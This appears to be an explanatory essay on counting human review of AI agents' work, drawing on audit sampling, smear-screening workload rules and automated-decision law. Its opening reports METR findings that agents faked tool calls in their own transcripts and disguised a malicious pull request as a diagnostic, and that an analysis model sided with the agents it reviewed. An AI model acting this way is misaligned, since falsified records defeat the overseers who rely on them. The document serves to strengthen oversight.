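METR disclosed faults in the analysis that affected all three properties of a good summary. Accuracy suffered because one analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not catch some of these errors for some time.

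An early search for deception missed that agents had learned to fake tool calls, so that a transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. A later search aimed at tampering found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but still missed several cases, including one by the agent that had set up the main message board. Because transcripts can be falsified in this way, even someone who reads one in full can be misled.

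The main reader, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not fully independent, because it was also one of the models under investigation and made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR found that it often took the side of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious pull request to Hugging Face and described it as a temporary network diagnostic. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the write-up might have overstated the problem. METR saw no specific evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol lied, but was not confident it would have noticed a lie.

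METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. It also concludes that the investigation would have been infeasible in the available time without the agents.

### The auditor's rule for reports a company writes about itself

Financial auditors have long had to decide how far to trust summaries from the companies they examine, such as a list of unpaid invoices produced by a company's own software. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. Under its standard *AS 1105*, an auditor who uses such information as evidence should test its accuracy and completeness, or the company's controls over them, and consider whether it is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

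The standard treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Questioning the company's staff is not enough on its own to support a conclusion. Collecting more evidence of the same type doesn't make up for poor quality.

These rules do not apply to AI agents, but they are easy to adapt. Asking an agent whether it did anything else is like an auditor questioning staff. Reading 50 summaries instead of 25 doubles the amount of evidence but makes no summary more complete. The standard also forbids auditors from projecting results from hand-picked items to the whole population. By the same logic, the snippets that METR's analysis agents chose as the most interesting can show that a behaviour occurred, but not how common it was.

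METR's investigators tested one product of the AI analysis as an auditor would. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators built a method for estimating them, with a lot of help from analysis agents. They then asked OpenAI for the correct times of 20 actions, and their estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

Completeness may be easier to test for agents than for invoices. An invoice that nobody entered in the accounts leaves no trace there, but most systems log an agent's tool calls automatically. A simple program can count the emails in the mail server's log and compare the total with the number in the summary, without a language model judging what matters. Some components of *Transect*, a free tool from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, similarly extract recorded events such as token use and messages from people, while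 others use language models to label what the agent was doing.

### Claim or inspection

Supporters of counting summaries as review can point out that people have long made decisions from summaries. A minister signs after reading a briefing, and a director approves a budget from a ten-page paper. As Pilditch and colleagues observe, reviewers' time can't grow in proportion to the volume of transcripts. A rule that counted only the reading of full transcripts would give nearly every company a figure close to zero, and would give no credit to a company that checks its summaries carefully.

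At OpenAI, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this idea on novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained GPT-3, an early large language model, to summarise short sections of a book and then summarise those summaries until one covered the whole book. With help from models trained on smaller parts of the task, people could judge the results quickly without having read the book. For about 5% of books, the final summary was as good as one written by a person.

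A judge who hasn't read the book can tell whether a summary is clear and whether it agrees with the section summaries. But if the summary of chapter 12 leaves out a murder, she won't learn of it from anything else she reads. People could instead compare every summary with the text it was made from. For a book of 100 sections, summarised in groups of ten, this takes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 comparisons. The checkers could split the reading, but between them they would still have to read the whole book.

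The opposing view is that a summary by the party under review is a claim, and reading a claim is not an inspection. The comparison with ministers and directors leaves out the other ways bad news reaches them. A director who reads a manager's report can also hear from customers, staff and accountants, and the manager may lose her job if she hides a loss. But an agent's closing summary may be the only account of the work that anybody reads.

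Having a second AI write the summary deals with only part of this objection. The second AI is not describing its own work, but its errors may be just as hard to find. Pilditch and colleagues warn that analysis by language models risks "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". Their tool can ask several models to label the same step, but they caution that agreement between models does not establish that a label is right, which requires comparison with a human expert's judgement. The tool also places its labels on a timeline of the whole run and links each one to its source, so a reviewer can find and read the original.

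For a coverage figure, the stronger view is that reading an AI-written summary doesn't count as reviewing the task. The denominator in "100% of tasks reviewed" is tasks, and a person who has read 50 summaries has inspected 50 summaries, not 50 tasks. This is true even if the summaries are excellent, although a low, measured omission rate makes the figure much more informative. If a summary leads the reviewer to open the transcript, the parts she reads count as inspected, just as they do when an AI monitor sends her a case.

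The invented company doesn't have to choose between 100% and 2%. Suppose its reviewer compared 10 random summaries with their transcripts and found one incomplete. The company could report that a person read AI-written summaries of all 50 tasks and the full transcripts of 10, and that 1 of those 10 summaries left out something important. It would also have to state which AI wrote the summaries, since readers would have more reason to doubt the other 40 if each agent had described its own work.

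## Population and sampling unit: what audit standards require

A reviewer who checks 10 of 50 summaries against their transcripts draws the 10 from a list of tasks. If the list leaves out a task, the reviewer can't sample it. Financial auditors have the same problem with invoices and payments, and when they use a sample, their standards require them to decide what they are counting and check that the list is complete.

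*Audit sampling* means testing fewer than all the items in a set to draw a conclusion about the whole set. The international standard on it is ISA 530, and Ireland's audit supervisor publishes a national edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022). The *population* is the whole set of data that the auditor samples from and draws conclusions about. It corresponds to the denominator of a coverage figure. The *sampling units* are "the individual items constituting a population", such as cheques, bank entries, invoices, customers' balances or single units of money. In the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 2315* describes the population as the items that make up the account balance or class of transactions of interest.

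Both standards require the auditor to match the population to the purpose of the test. The purpose also determines what counts as an error. If a clerk records a customer's payment under another customer's name, the total that customers owe is still correct, so the mistake may not count as an error in a test of that total. It could matter a great deal in a test for fraud.

Testing whether people reviewed an agent's payments is different from testing whether the payments were right. The PCAOB standard makes this distinction for ordinary payments, since a payment without a record of the required approval may still be proper. The standard also treats sampling as generally unsuitable for testing controls that leave no documentary evidence. That would include a claim that users were ready to interrupt an agent, because readiness leaves no record.

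### A refund log with missing entries

A hypothetical online shop lets an AI agent decide on refunds. In one year the agent approves 12,000 refunds and the bank pays all of them, but the agent's log has only 11,400 entries because the logging software failed during several busy periods. The manager doesn't know that entries are missing and wants to find out how many refunds were wrong.

Suppose 114 of the 11,400 logged refunds (1%) were wrong, and so were 120 of the 600 missing ones (20%). The missing refunds had a higher error rate because the agent often couldn't load a customer's order while the systems were overloaded. The true error rate is 234 ÷ 12,000, or 1.95%. A sample from the log will give about 1%, and so will reading all 11,400 entries. A bigger sample makes the manager more certain about the log, but it can't include any of the missing 600.

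Under AS 2315, an auditor looking for omitted items should select from a source that includes them. To find sales a company never recorded, for example, she can start from shipping documents and look for each shipment in the accounts. The shop's manager can do the same with the bank's list of payments, drawing payments at random and looking for each one in the log. One payment in 20 has no log entry, so a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of these payments (1 − 0.95^60).

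| Start from | Look for a match in | What the test can find | What it can't find |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log | Bank payments | Logged refunds that the bank never paid | Payments with no log entry |
| Bank payments | The log | Payments with no log entry | Logged refunds that the bank never paid |

Equal totals don't prove that a log is complete, although comparing totals is quicker than tracing payments and would reveal the gap here. If the software had also recorded 600 other refunds twice, the log would hold 12,000 entries and the totals would agree. Tracing individual payments would still find the missing refunds. Because the bank's list is complete, tracing also avoids the assumptions needed to estimate undeclared AI work from two incomplete lists.

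The manager also has to consider where the bank's list came from. If a colleague exported it and sent it to him as a spreadsheet, somebody could have removed lines before he received it. WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025) describes a new US requirement that auditors evaluate the reliability of outside information a company gives them in electronic form.

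An incomplete log distorts review coverage as well as error rates. If the shop's staff had read every entry in the log, they could report 100% coverage, but they would have read only 95% of the refunds.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the manager draws 60 refunds at random from the bank's list, finds a log entry for each, reads them all and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

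(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

If more than 4.9% of the refunds were wrong, fewer than one sample in 20 would contain no wrong refunds. Even with an error-free sample, the shop could still have about 580 wrong refunds among its 12,000.

AS 2315 gives an example with the same numbers. If an auditor can tolerate an error rate of 5% and finds no errors in 60 items, she may conclude that there is an acceptably low risk that the true rate is higher. If she finds two or more, she may conclude that the risk is too high. Two errors in 60 is a rate of 3.3%, but the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 10%.

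Once a population is large, its size hardly affects what a sample can show, as both standards recognise. A clean sample of 60 gives an upper limit of 4.9% on the error rate whether the shop paid 12,000 refunds or 1.2 million, although review coverage falls from 0.5% to 0.005%. Finding no errors in 600 random refunds out of 1.2 million shows that the error rate is probably below 0.5%, while finding none in 60 out of 600 shows only that it is probably below about 5%, even though coverage is 200 times as high. Coverage is therefore a poor measure of what a random sample can show about the rest of the work.

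The manager also needs a rule for missing records. In a sample of 60 bank payments, about three would have no log entry, so he couldn't see how the agent had decided and might want to replace them with three others. ISA 530 allows a replacement when the test doesn't apply to an item, for instance a cheque that the company properly cancelled. If the documents are lost and no suitable alternative test exists, the auditor must count the item as an error. AS 2315 has a similar rule for tests of controls but leaves room for judgement.

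If the manager replaced the three and found no errors, he would report an upper limit of 4.9%. If he instead counted them as errors, he would report a rate of 5% and an upper limit of about 12%.

### The single euro as a unit

Refunds differ in size. Suppose the shop paid 11,800 refunds of 20 euros and 200 of 1,000 euros, 436,000 euros in all. If all 200 large refunds were wrong, the shop would have lost 200,000 euros. A random sample of 60 refunds would miss all of the large ones 36% of the time.

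ISA 530 lets the auditor use a single unit of currency as the sampling unit instead. The manager would number the 436,000 euros and divide the total by 60 to get an interval of about 7,267. He would pick a random euro from the first interval and every 7,267th euro after it, then review the whole refund containing each selected euro. A 20-euro refund has a 0.3% chance of selection, and a 1,000-euro refund 14%. On average, about 28 of the 60 refunds would be large, compared with one in the ordinary sample. If he finds no errors, at most roughly 4.9% of the money, or about 21,000 euros, went to wrong refunds.

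This method is good at finding overpayments and poor at finding underpayments. If the agent paid 20 euros when it should have paid 1,000, the refund has a 0.3% chance of selection. A refund that the agent wrongly refused has no chance of selection, because the agent paid nothing.

The manager could also divide the refunds into groups, which auditors call *strata*. If he checked all 200 large refunds and a random 60 of the small ones, and found no errors, at most about 11,500 euros would have gone to wrong refunds. This limit is tighter than the euro sample's, but he would have to read 260 refunds instead of 60. Under ISA 530, results from one stratum apply only to that stratum, so if he checked only the 200 large refunds, he would cover 46% of the money but learn nothing about the other 11,800 decisions.

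A code reviewer could sample lines in the same way. In the first section's hypothetical week, 60% of the changed lines were in the 20 long pull requests that the reviewer skipped. If she had drawn 30 lines at random and read the pull request containing each one, about 18 of them would have come from the pull requests she skipped.

### Many steps in few decisions

Suppose each refund decision takes the agent 25 steps, such as opening the order, reading the returns policy and writing to the customer. A manager who reads 60 decisions in full has read 1,500 steps. If he counted these as 1,500 independent items and found no errors, he would calculate a 95% upper limit on the error rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/1500), or about 0.2%.

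That figure is much too low, because steps in the same decision tend to go right or wrong together. An agent that opens the wrong order at step 2 will probably make mistakes in many of the next 23 steps. The audit standard ISA 530 largely rules out *block selection* (taking a run of neighbouring items as the sample) for a similar reason. Neighbouring items usually resemble each other more than they resemble items elsewhere in the population.

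Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*. If each decision has *m* steps and the correlation between steps in the same decision is *ρ*, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The correlation is 0 if an error in one step doesn't make errors in the decision's other steps more likely, and 1 if all the steps in a decision are right or wrong together. With a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.5 = 13. Dividing 1,500 by 13 gives about 115 effective steps, and the upper limit rises to 2.6%.

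| Correlation within a decision | Design effect | Effective steps | 95% upper limit on wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 441 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 13 | 115 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 25 | 60 | 4.9% |

The correction is approximate because the formula describes the precision of an average, not of a sample without errors. The manager also can't estimate the correlation from a clean sample, which contains no errors to compare. He would have to take it from earlier samples that contained errors, or assume that it is 1. For the share of *refunds* that are wrong, he has 60 observations and a limit of 4.9% whatever the correlation.

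He could learn more about steps from the same amount of reading by spreading it across more decisions. If he read five steps in each of 300 decisions, the design effect would be 3, the effective sample would be 500 steps and the limit would be 0.6%. But each step would be harder to judge without the other 20 in its decision. He also wouldn't have read any decision in full, so his coverage of decisions would be zero under the all-parts rule.

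### Software that tests every item

*The Continuous Auditor*, published by the software vendor ChatFin, declares sampling "obsolete" in 2026 because AI agents can review 100% of transactions. Wang and Vasudevan's *From Sampling to Continuous Assurance* makes a more specific case for *full-population testing*, arguing that AI can turn customers' statements into structured data, which software can then compare with the company's own records. Thomson Reuters' product page for *Audit Intelligence Analyze* says automatic analysis will let auditors test a smaller sample by concentrating on high-risk transactions.

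People then mainly see what the software picks out. *Full Population Testing vs Sampling*, also from a vendor, describes a test of 10,000 transactions that produces 300 exceptions, some of which a second rule may clear without an auditor. If the second rule cleared 200, people would look at 100 transactions, or 1% of the total, while the software's coverage would still be 100%, as with the AI monitors described earlier.

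In the US, the PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) cover "technology-assisted analysis", the use of software tools to analyse electronic information. Such an analysis can cover every transaction in an account and return dozens or hundreds of items that meet the auditor's criteria. The amendments deal with how the auditor investigates those items, for instance whether one is a misstatement or points to a weak control. They aren't specific to AI and don't require auditors to use such tools. According to the PCAOB, they apply to audits of fiscal years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. In *Chair Williams Statement on Adoption of Amendments to Clarify Auditor Responsibilities*, the board's chair warned that auditors who don't properly investigate the items may miss misstatements.

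*AI in audit* (2025), from Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes an invented firm that uses an AI tool to check all of a retailer's journals (entries in its accounting records) for signs of fraud. The tool scores each journal by how unusual it is, and the auditors follow up those it rates as high risk. Journals that staff always post to the wrong kind of account may not look unusual, so the firm adds fixed rules to catch them.

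The example also shows why people need to ask the reason for a flag. The tool flags some journals because their values are uncommon for their description. The auditors find that these values are correct, and that the description is wrong on *other* journals, which the tool had not flagged. They would have missed those errors if they had only cleared the flagged journals one by one.

The firm has to establish that the accounting data are complete before it runs the tool. Otherwise, a test of "all journals" covers only the journals in the file. Even with complete data, the test may miss errors. AS 2315, in the wording in force until 15 December 2026, states that an auditor may apply a procedure to all transactions and still fail to detect a material misstatement.

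The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which covers language models and agents, cautions that an AI procedure may produce results for an entire population but be less conclusive about each item than traditional audit work. The FRC describes it as the first such guidance from any audit regulator (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026).

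Two examples in the guidance show how much the auditor's part can vary. In one, a language model reads all of a company's uploaded sales contracts for signs that it may have misstated its revenue, and software uses those signs to give each contract a risk score. The auditors test the contracts that score above a threshold, check that the overall result fits what they know of the company, and decide cases that the tool refers to them. By default, nobody checks the scores contract by contract. In the other example, a model summarises the minutes of board meetings, and the auditor must also read the minutes. The fictional firm in that example thinks a better tool might make this unnecessary, but it isn't confident that current models are consistent enough.

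The AI reads 100% of the documents in both examples. Auditors read all of the minutes, but perhaps only a small share of the contracts. If 50 of 1,000 contracts scored above the threshold, auditors would test 5%. Finding no errors in those 50 would not put an upper limit on errors in the other 950, because the 50 are a separate stratum, not a random sample. The firm may have good reason to believe that the other 950 are safer, but that belief rests mostly on its earlier tests of the tool.

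The FRC also distinguishes *review* of a tool's final output from *oversight* of an agent while it is running, for example when a person checks an intermediate result or authorises an action. Companies often combine the two, but they could report a separate figure for each.

### Where the comparison with auditing stops

Auditors can test a company's records against outside evidence, such as bank statements and delivery notes. Some of an agent's work also leaves outside evidence, such as a refund that appears at the bank. But a refused refund produces no payment, so to count refusals a shop would have to start from customers' requests. If customers make those requests in a chat window that only the agent's software records, there may be no separate list of them. There may also be no separate record of advice the agent gives in conversation, or of most files it reads.

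The model provider's bill can partly fill the gap, because it shows how many tokens the shop used. If the bill shows 5% more tokens than the log accounts for, some work is probably missing from the log. But the bill doesn't show what that work was, and a shop that runs a model on its own computers doesn't receive one.

An outside record is also useful only if the agent can't change it. METR's investigators found agents that had faked tool calls in their own transcripts. An agent that could edit both its log and the shop's copy of the payment list could make the two match, but altering the bank's copy would be much harder.

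Another difference is how well the person reads. The calculation for a clean sample assumes that the reviewer notices every error. AS 2315 takes the view that good planning, supervision and conduct of the firm's work can make the risk of overlooking errors negligible. For people who check AI work, that is doubtful. If a reviewer notices a share *c* of the errors in what she reads, the upper limit becomes

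4.9% ÷ c

If the manager catches 50% of errors, the limit is about 10%. If he catches 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers rejected dangerous commands, it is 36%. A manager reading whole decisions at his own pace would probably do better than testers answering one prompt after another, but the shop can't know how much better unless it plants some errors and counts how many he finds.

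Sampling is also a weak way to rule out rare but serious harm. An auditor can accept small errors as long as their total stays below an amount that would mislead investors. But some mistakes an agent could make, such as deleting a customer database, are unacceptable even once. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one action in 10,000 is dangerous, reviewers would need to read about 30,000 random, independent actions without finding a dangerous one.

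Auditors deal with the equivalent problem by examining some items individually, such as those where a single misstatement could be too large to accept, and sampling the rest. A company could examine its agents' irreversible actions individually in the same way. But these would be harder to find, because an auditor can sort a list of amounts, while an agent's log usually doesn't record how much damage an action could do.

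## Cervical smear screening: a legal rule for counting partly machine-read slides

Auditors usually decide for themselves how many items to read, but in the United States, people who screen smears for cervical cancer have a federal limit on how many slides they may read in a day. When machines began choosing parts of each slide for them to look at, regulators decided to count looking at those parts as reading half a slide.

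In a Pap test, a clinician collects cells from the cervix, and a laboratory puts them on a glass slide and stains them. A *cytotechnologist*, a specialist trained to recognise abnormal cells, examines the slide under a microscope. The slide may hold 5,000 to 100,000 cells, of which only a few may be abnormal. If she finds any, a senior specialist checks the slide. If she finds none, the laboratory normally reports a negative result. A second person has to review only 10% of these negative slides before the result is reported, so most of them are seen by only one person.

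### One hundred slides a day

Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, traces the limit to a 1987 newspaper article about "Pap mills" that gave screeners an incentive to rush. Some laboratories at the time paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) in 1988.

The regulation is section 493.1274 of title 42 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules. It allows each person at most 100 slides in any 24-hour period, at all the laboratories where she works combined, and each slide holds one patient's specimen. She must take at least eight hours over 100 slides, and a shorter day lowers the limit in proportion:

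maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 ÷ 8

Someone who screens for four hours may therefore read up to 50 slides, or one every 4.8 minutes, so a laboratory that read a single slide all year could break the rule by reading it in four minutes.

The regulation describes 100 as an absolute maximum that "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". Each laboratory must set a personal limit for every reader, based on that reader's accuracy, and reassess it at least every six months. The maximum seems to have become the norm. Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories for the College of American Pathologists, estimated that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists had a personal limit of 100. He told Paxton that he had never seen a laboratory catch one of its readers going over the limit. The forms recorded the number of slides, but somebody had to work out with a calculator whether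 the reader's hours were long enough for that number.

States can set stricter limits. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) allows 80 gynecologic slides, or up to 96 with the laboratory director's approval, though the department proposed in August to raise the limit to 100.

### Counting a slide that a machine has searched

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep Imaging System in 2003 and a competitor, FocalPoint GS, in 2008. Both scan a slide and mark *fields of view*, the small areas that most need a person's attention. ThinPrep marks 22 and FocalPoint marks 10. The cytotechnologist examines all of them, and if they look normal she can report the slide as negative without searching the rest. If she sees anything abnormal, she must examine the whole slide, which laboratories call a full manual review.

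The FDA originally allowed 200 slides a day with ThinPrep and 170 with FocalPoint, but the instructions didn't explain how to count a slide read both ways, and inspectors from different bodies counted differently. The FDA settled the matter in July 2010 with *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload*. The times in the last column come from *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation by an FDA official.

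| What the person examined | Counts as | Minutes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Marked fields only | 0.5 slide | 2.4 |
| Whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 |
| Marked fields, then whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 |

The total may not exceed 100. If a cytotechnologist looks at the marked fields of 150 slides and then examines 30 of them in full, her day counts as 120 × 0.5 + 30 × 1.5 = 105 slides under the 2010 rule, which is over the limit. The old ThinPrep limit of 200 would have allowed this workload.

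If she never needs a full review, she can read 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200 slides, twice the manual maximum. In general, if she examines a share *r* of the slides in full after looking at the fields, the average slide counts as 0.5 × (1 − r) + 1.5 × r, or 0.5 + r. Her limit is then

maximum slides = 100 ÷ (0.5 + r)

| Slides that also get a full review | Maximum slides a day |
|---|---|
| 0% | 200 |
| 3% | 188 |
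| 20% | 142 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 100% | 66 |

Once half the slides need a full review, the machine no longer raises the limit at all.

Some people in the field objected to the weight of 1.5. According to Bredt, they argued that a reader who has looked at the fields already has an impression of the slide, so the two readings together should count as one slide. If 20% of slides received a full review, this change would raise the maximum from 142 to 166.

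The weight also gives readers an incentive not to search the whole slide. A full search triples the slide's count and uses up room for two more slides read only in the marked fields. A reader under pressure to finish a large batch therefore has a reason to decide that a doubtful cell is normal.

### Evidence on how fast people can read

The numbers in the rule have little evidence behind them. The limit of 100 is based on expert consensus, according to Gutierrez, and the original limits for the imaging systems came from the manufacturers' trials. In the ThinPrep trial, eight cytotechnologists had average daily rates of between 109 and 230 slides. The highest daily rate, 320, was extrapolated from the highest hourly rate to eight hours, and nobody read that many slides in a day. The person with the average of 230 screened for only about 4.5 hours a day, which comes to about 129 slides.

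Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, tested what happens when cytotechnologists using ThinPrep screen faster. Three cytotechnologists screened 9,667 slides over eight weeks. They worked at their usual speed for three weeks, as fast as they felt was safe for the next three, and towards a target about 15% higher for the last two. Colleagues outside the study rescreened every slide.

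| | Usual speed | Fastest phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides a day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides that got a full review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Missed abnormal cases, as the paper reports them | 3.8% | 7.0% |

In interviews afterwards, the readers said they had raised their threshold for calling a cell abnormal and ignored subtle signs that would normally have led them to a full review. They had also stopped glancing outside the marked fields, and sometimes couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier.

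The 2010 rule would have allowed this pace. With 20.1% of slides fully reviewed, 118.5 slides count as about 83, and the maximum is 84 for the 6.7 hours a day that the paper reports.

The study is small, though, and its figures are not entirely consistent. The paper lists 300 abnormal findings among 3,107 slides in the last phase, which would be 9.7% instead of 8.3%. Adding up the three readers' totals gives 267, or 8.6%. A drop from 10.4% to 8.6% is unlikely to be chance, but a drop to 9.7% could be. The rise in missed cases from 11 to 21 was not statistically significant. The evidence that readers did fewer full reviews is stronger.

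Accuracy also fell at high speed in other studies. Elsheikh (2015) describes a similar experiment with FocalPoint, also with three readers, and a review of the ThinPrep studies that he wrote with Andrew Renshaw. In the review, daily workload made no difference to accuracy below 60 slides. Between 60 and 103, the machine helped readers find more high-grade lesions, the more serious precancerous changes. Above 103, that benefit disappeared. These figures count each slide as one. In most of the missed cases, the machine had marked at least one field with abnormal cells, but the reader had not recognised them.

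In 2011 the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that a laboratory's readers average no more than 70 slides a day, counted by the FDA's method, with at most seven hours of screening. Because 70 is an average for the laboratory, individual readers may exceed it. The society also recommended a full review of at least 15% of machine-marked slides, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal results if that is higher. This minimum counters the incentive to skip full reviews. When 20% of slides get a full review, 70 counted slides are 100 actual slides, which is about the number beyond which the machine stopped helping in Elsheikh's review. Elsheikh contributed to much of the research behind these figures.

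The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has since collected better data on time by timing 102 cytotechnologists. The median time for a full manual review was close to the 4.8 minutes that the limit implies. Gutierrez noted that regulators might have to change the limit of 100 if they used the 75th percentile to leave room for slower readings. He proposed giving each reader her own weights, starting from the median times and updating them from her performance over the previous two to four weeks. If performance meant speed alone, a reader who began to rush would get lower weights and so a higher limit. Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a fixed range, which would restrict this effect but not remove it.

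### Galleries of images chosen by AI

In early 2024 the FDA authorised the Genius Digital Diagnostics System from Hologic, the maker of ThinPrep. It photographs the entire slide, and an AI algorithm picks out cells and clusters of cells for the reader to view on a screen. According to FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, the gallery has five rows of six images, with another six available in each row. If each image showed one cell, 30 images would show between 0.03% and 0.6% of the cells on a slide. The true share is somewhat higher because some images show clusters.

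The FDA kept the old weights, so a case read only from the gallery counts as half a slide, and a case also examined in full under the microscope counts as one and a half. The limit is therefore 200 gallery-only cases, or 100 slides, in a day of at least eight hours. In the agency's example, 180 gallery-only cases and six cases read both ways count as 90 + 9 = 99 slides.

A complete reading requires more here than in many of the reviews described in earlier sections. Hologic's user instructions, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), require the reader to look at every object in the gallery, because the images are not ordered by importance. It is less clear whether "every object" includes the 30 optional images. A reader can also browse the digital image of the whole slide, but this appears to add nothing to her count, since only a full review of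 the glass slide does. Two people could therefore look at very different amounts of the same case and each record half a slide.

Hologic tested the system on 1,994 slides at four laboratories. Three teams at each laboratory read every slide by hand, then with ThinPrep's marked fields, then with Genius. For high-grade lesions and cancer combined, readers identified 81.5% of the abnormal cases with Genius, 77.9% with marked fields and 74.0% by hand. They also raised more false alarms with Genius, correctly clearing 94.8% of the remaining cases compared with 97.2% by hand. At one laboratory, readers caught fewer abnormal cases of all kinds with Genius than by hand (87.7% against 93.2%).

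Some features of the test may have favoured the new system. The teams always used Genius last, after reading every slide twice, although at least two weeks passed between readings and the order of the slides changed. About 36% of the readings were of abnormal slides, whereas the readers in Elsheikh's study reported about one slide in ten as abnormal. Readers may stay more alert when they expect abnormal slides more often.

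In the same study, the 12 cytotechnologists' median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case, and 11 of the 12 were faster than the 144 seconds that the half-slide weight allows. At 46 seconds per case, a person could review more than 600 cases in eight hours, so she would reach the limit of 200 long before the eight hours were up. However, some cases took more than ten minutes, and slow cases pull the average above the median.

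The FDA found almost no relation between a reader's median time and her accuracy. But it compared different people, and the fastest may have been the most skilled. Elsheikh and colleagues had compared the same people at different speeds, which better tests what happens when a laboratory asks its staff to hurry. The Genius readers were also not working on the study full time, so their results cannot show how well anyone reads the 200th case of the day.

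### What the half measures

The FDA's weights measure a reader's effort. A woman whose slide counted as half still receives a complete result, and the laboratory would record her slide as screened. If a laboratory used the weights to calculate coverage and read every slide both ways, it would report 150%. A company that used similar weights to calculate coverage of AI work would have to count each item as no more than one.

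Suppose a company has 1,000 AI-written documents. Its staff read 200 in full, read only the AI-marked passages in another 600, and never opened the remaining 200. Coverage is 80% under the any-part rule and 20% under the all-parts rule. If each partly read document counts as half, coverage is (200 + 600 × 0.5) ÷ 1,000, or 50%. If each counts as a tenth, coverage is 26%.

The right weight depends on what the company wants to know. Reading a gallery seems to count as about half a slide or less by time, and as a tiny fraction of a slide by the number of cells a person sees. For finding high-grade lesions, it counted as slightly more than a full manual reading in Hologic's test. A company could estimate a weight based on detection for its own documents by planting errors and comparing how many its staff find when they read only the marked passages with how many they find when they read everything.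 It would need to run the test at the speed its staff actually work, and repeat it whenever it changed the AI that marks the passages.

A single weighted percentage is also hard for outsiders to check. If the laboratories' records keep the three kinds of reading apart, anyone who thinks half is too generous can recalculate the total with another weight. The company could make this possible too by publishing the 200, the 600 and the 200 next to its 50%.

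## What the law counts as a human decision or a human review

The American rule for smear slides sets a daily maximum and a weight for each kind of reading, but laws on automated decisions and AI-written text mostly contain no such numbers. Under these laws, whether a ban, a right or a labelling requirement applies depends on whether a person took part. Courts and regulators therefore have to decide what the person must take part in and what they must do. The European Union has one test for decisions about people and another for published text. The United Kingdom uses a modified version of the EU's test for decisions, and Singapore has proposed a test for individual actions by AI agents.

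### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right works as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody complains. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

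An organisation can stay outside the prohibition by having a person decide. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerned which step counted as the decision. A lender had refused OQ a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

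The court disagreed and held that a score is itself a decision when it plays a determining role in whether a bank grants credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation, and the bank generally couldn't give one because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

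The judgment moves the unit being counted to a point before the human signature. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications and a clerk signs the decision on each. The clerk refuses 1,960 of the 2,000 applications with low scores. If the unit is the signed decision, a person made 100% of the decisions. If a low score is already a decision, software made 2,000 of them and a person made the other 80%. If every score is a decision, a person made none. The German court's finding was about low scores, so 80% is the safer reading.

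The court gave no percentage at which a lender starts to rely too heavily on a score. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores, so a lender that often departed from the scores might get a different result. A high rate of agreement doesn't settle whether a lender relies too heavily on the scores. A careful clerk might refuse 98% of low-scoring applicants because the scores are accurate, though a clerk who doesn't know how the agency produced a score can hardly check it.

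### What Uber's reviewers had done

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on whether humans had meaningfully intervened when Uber closed four drivers' accounts for fraud. Uber told the court that software had detected possible fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team had then made the final decision under internal protocols. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making*, the lower court had accepted this and found that a unanimous decision by two employees was enough to count as "meaningful human intervention".

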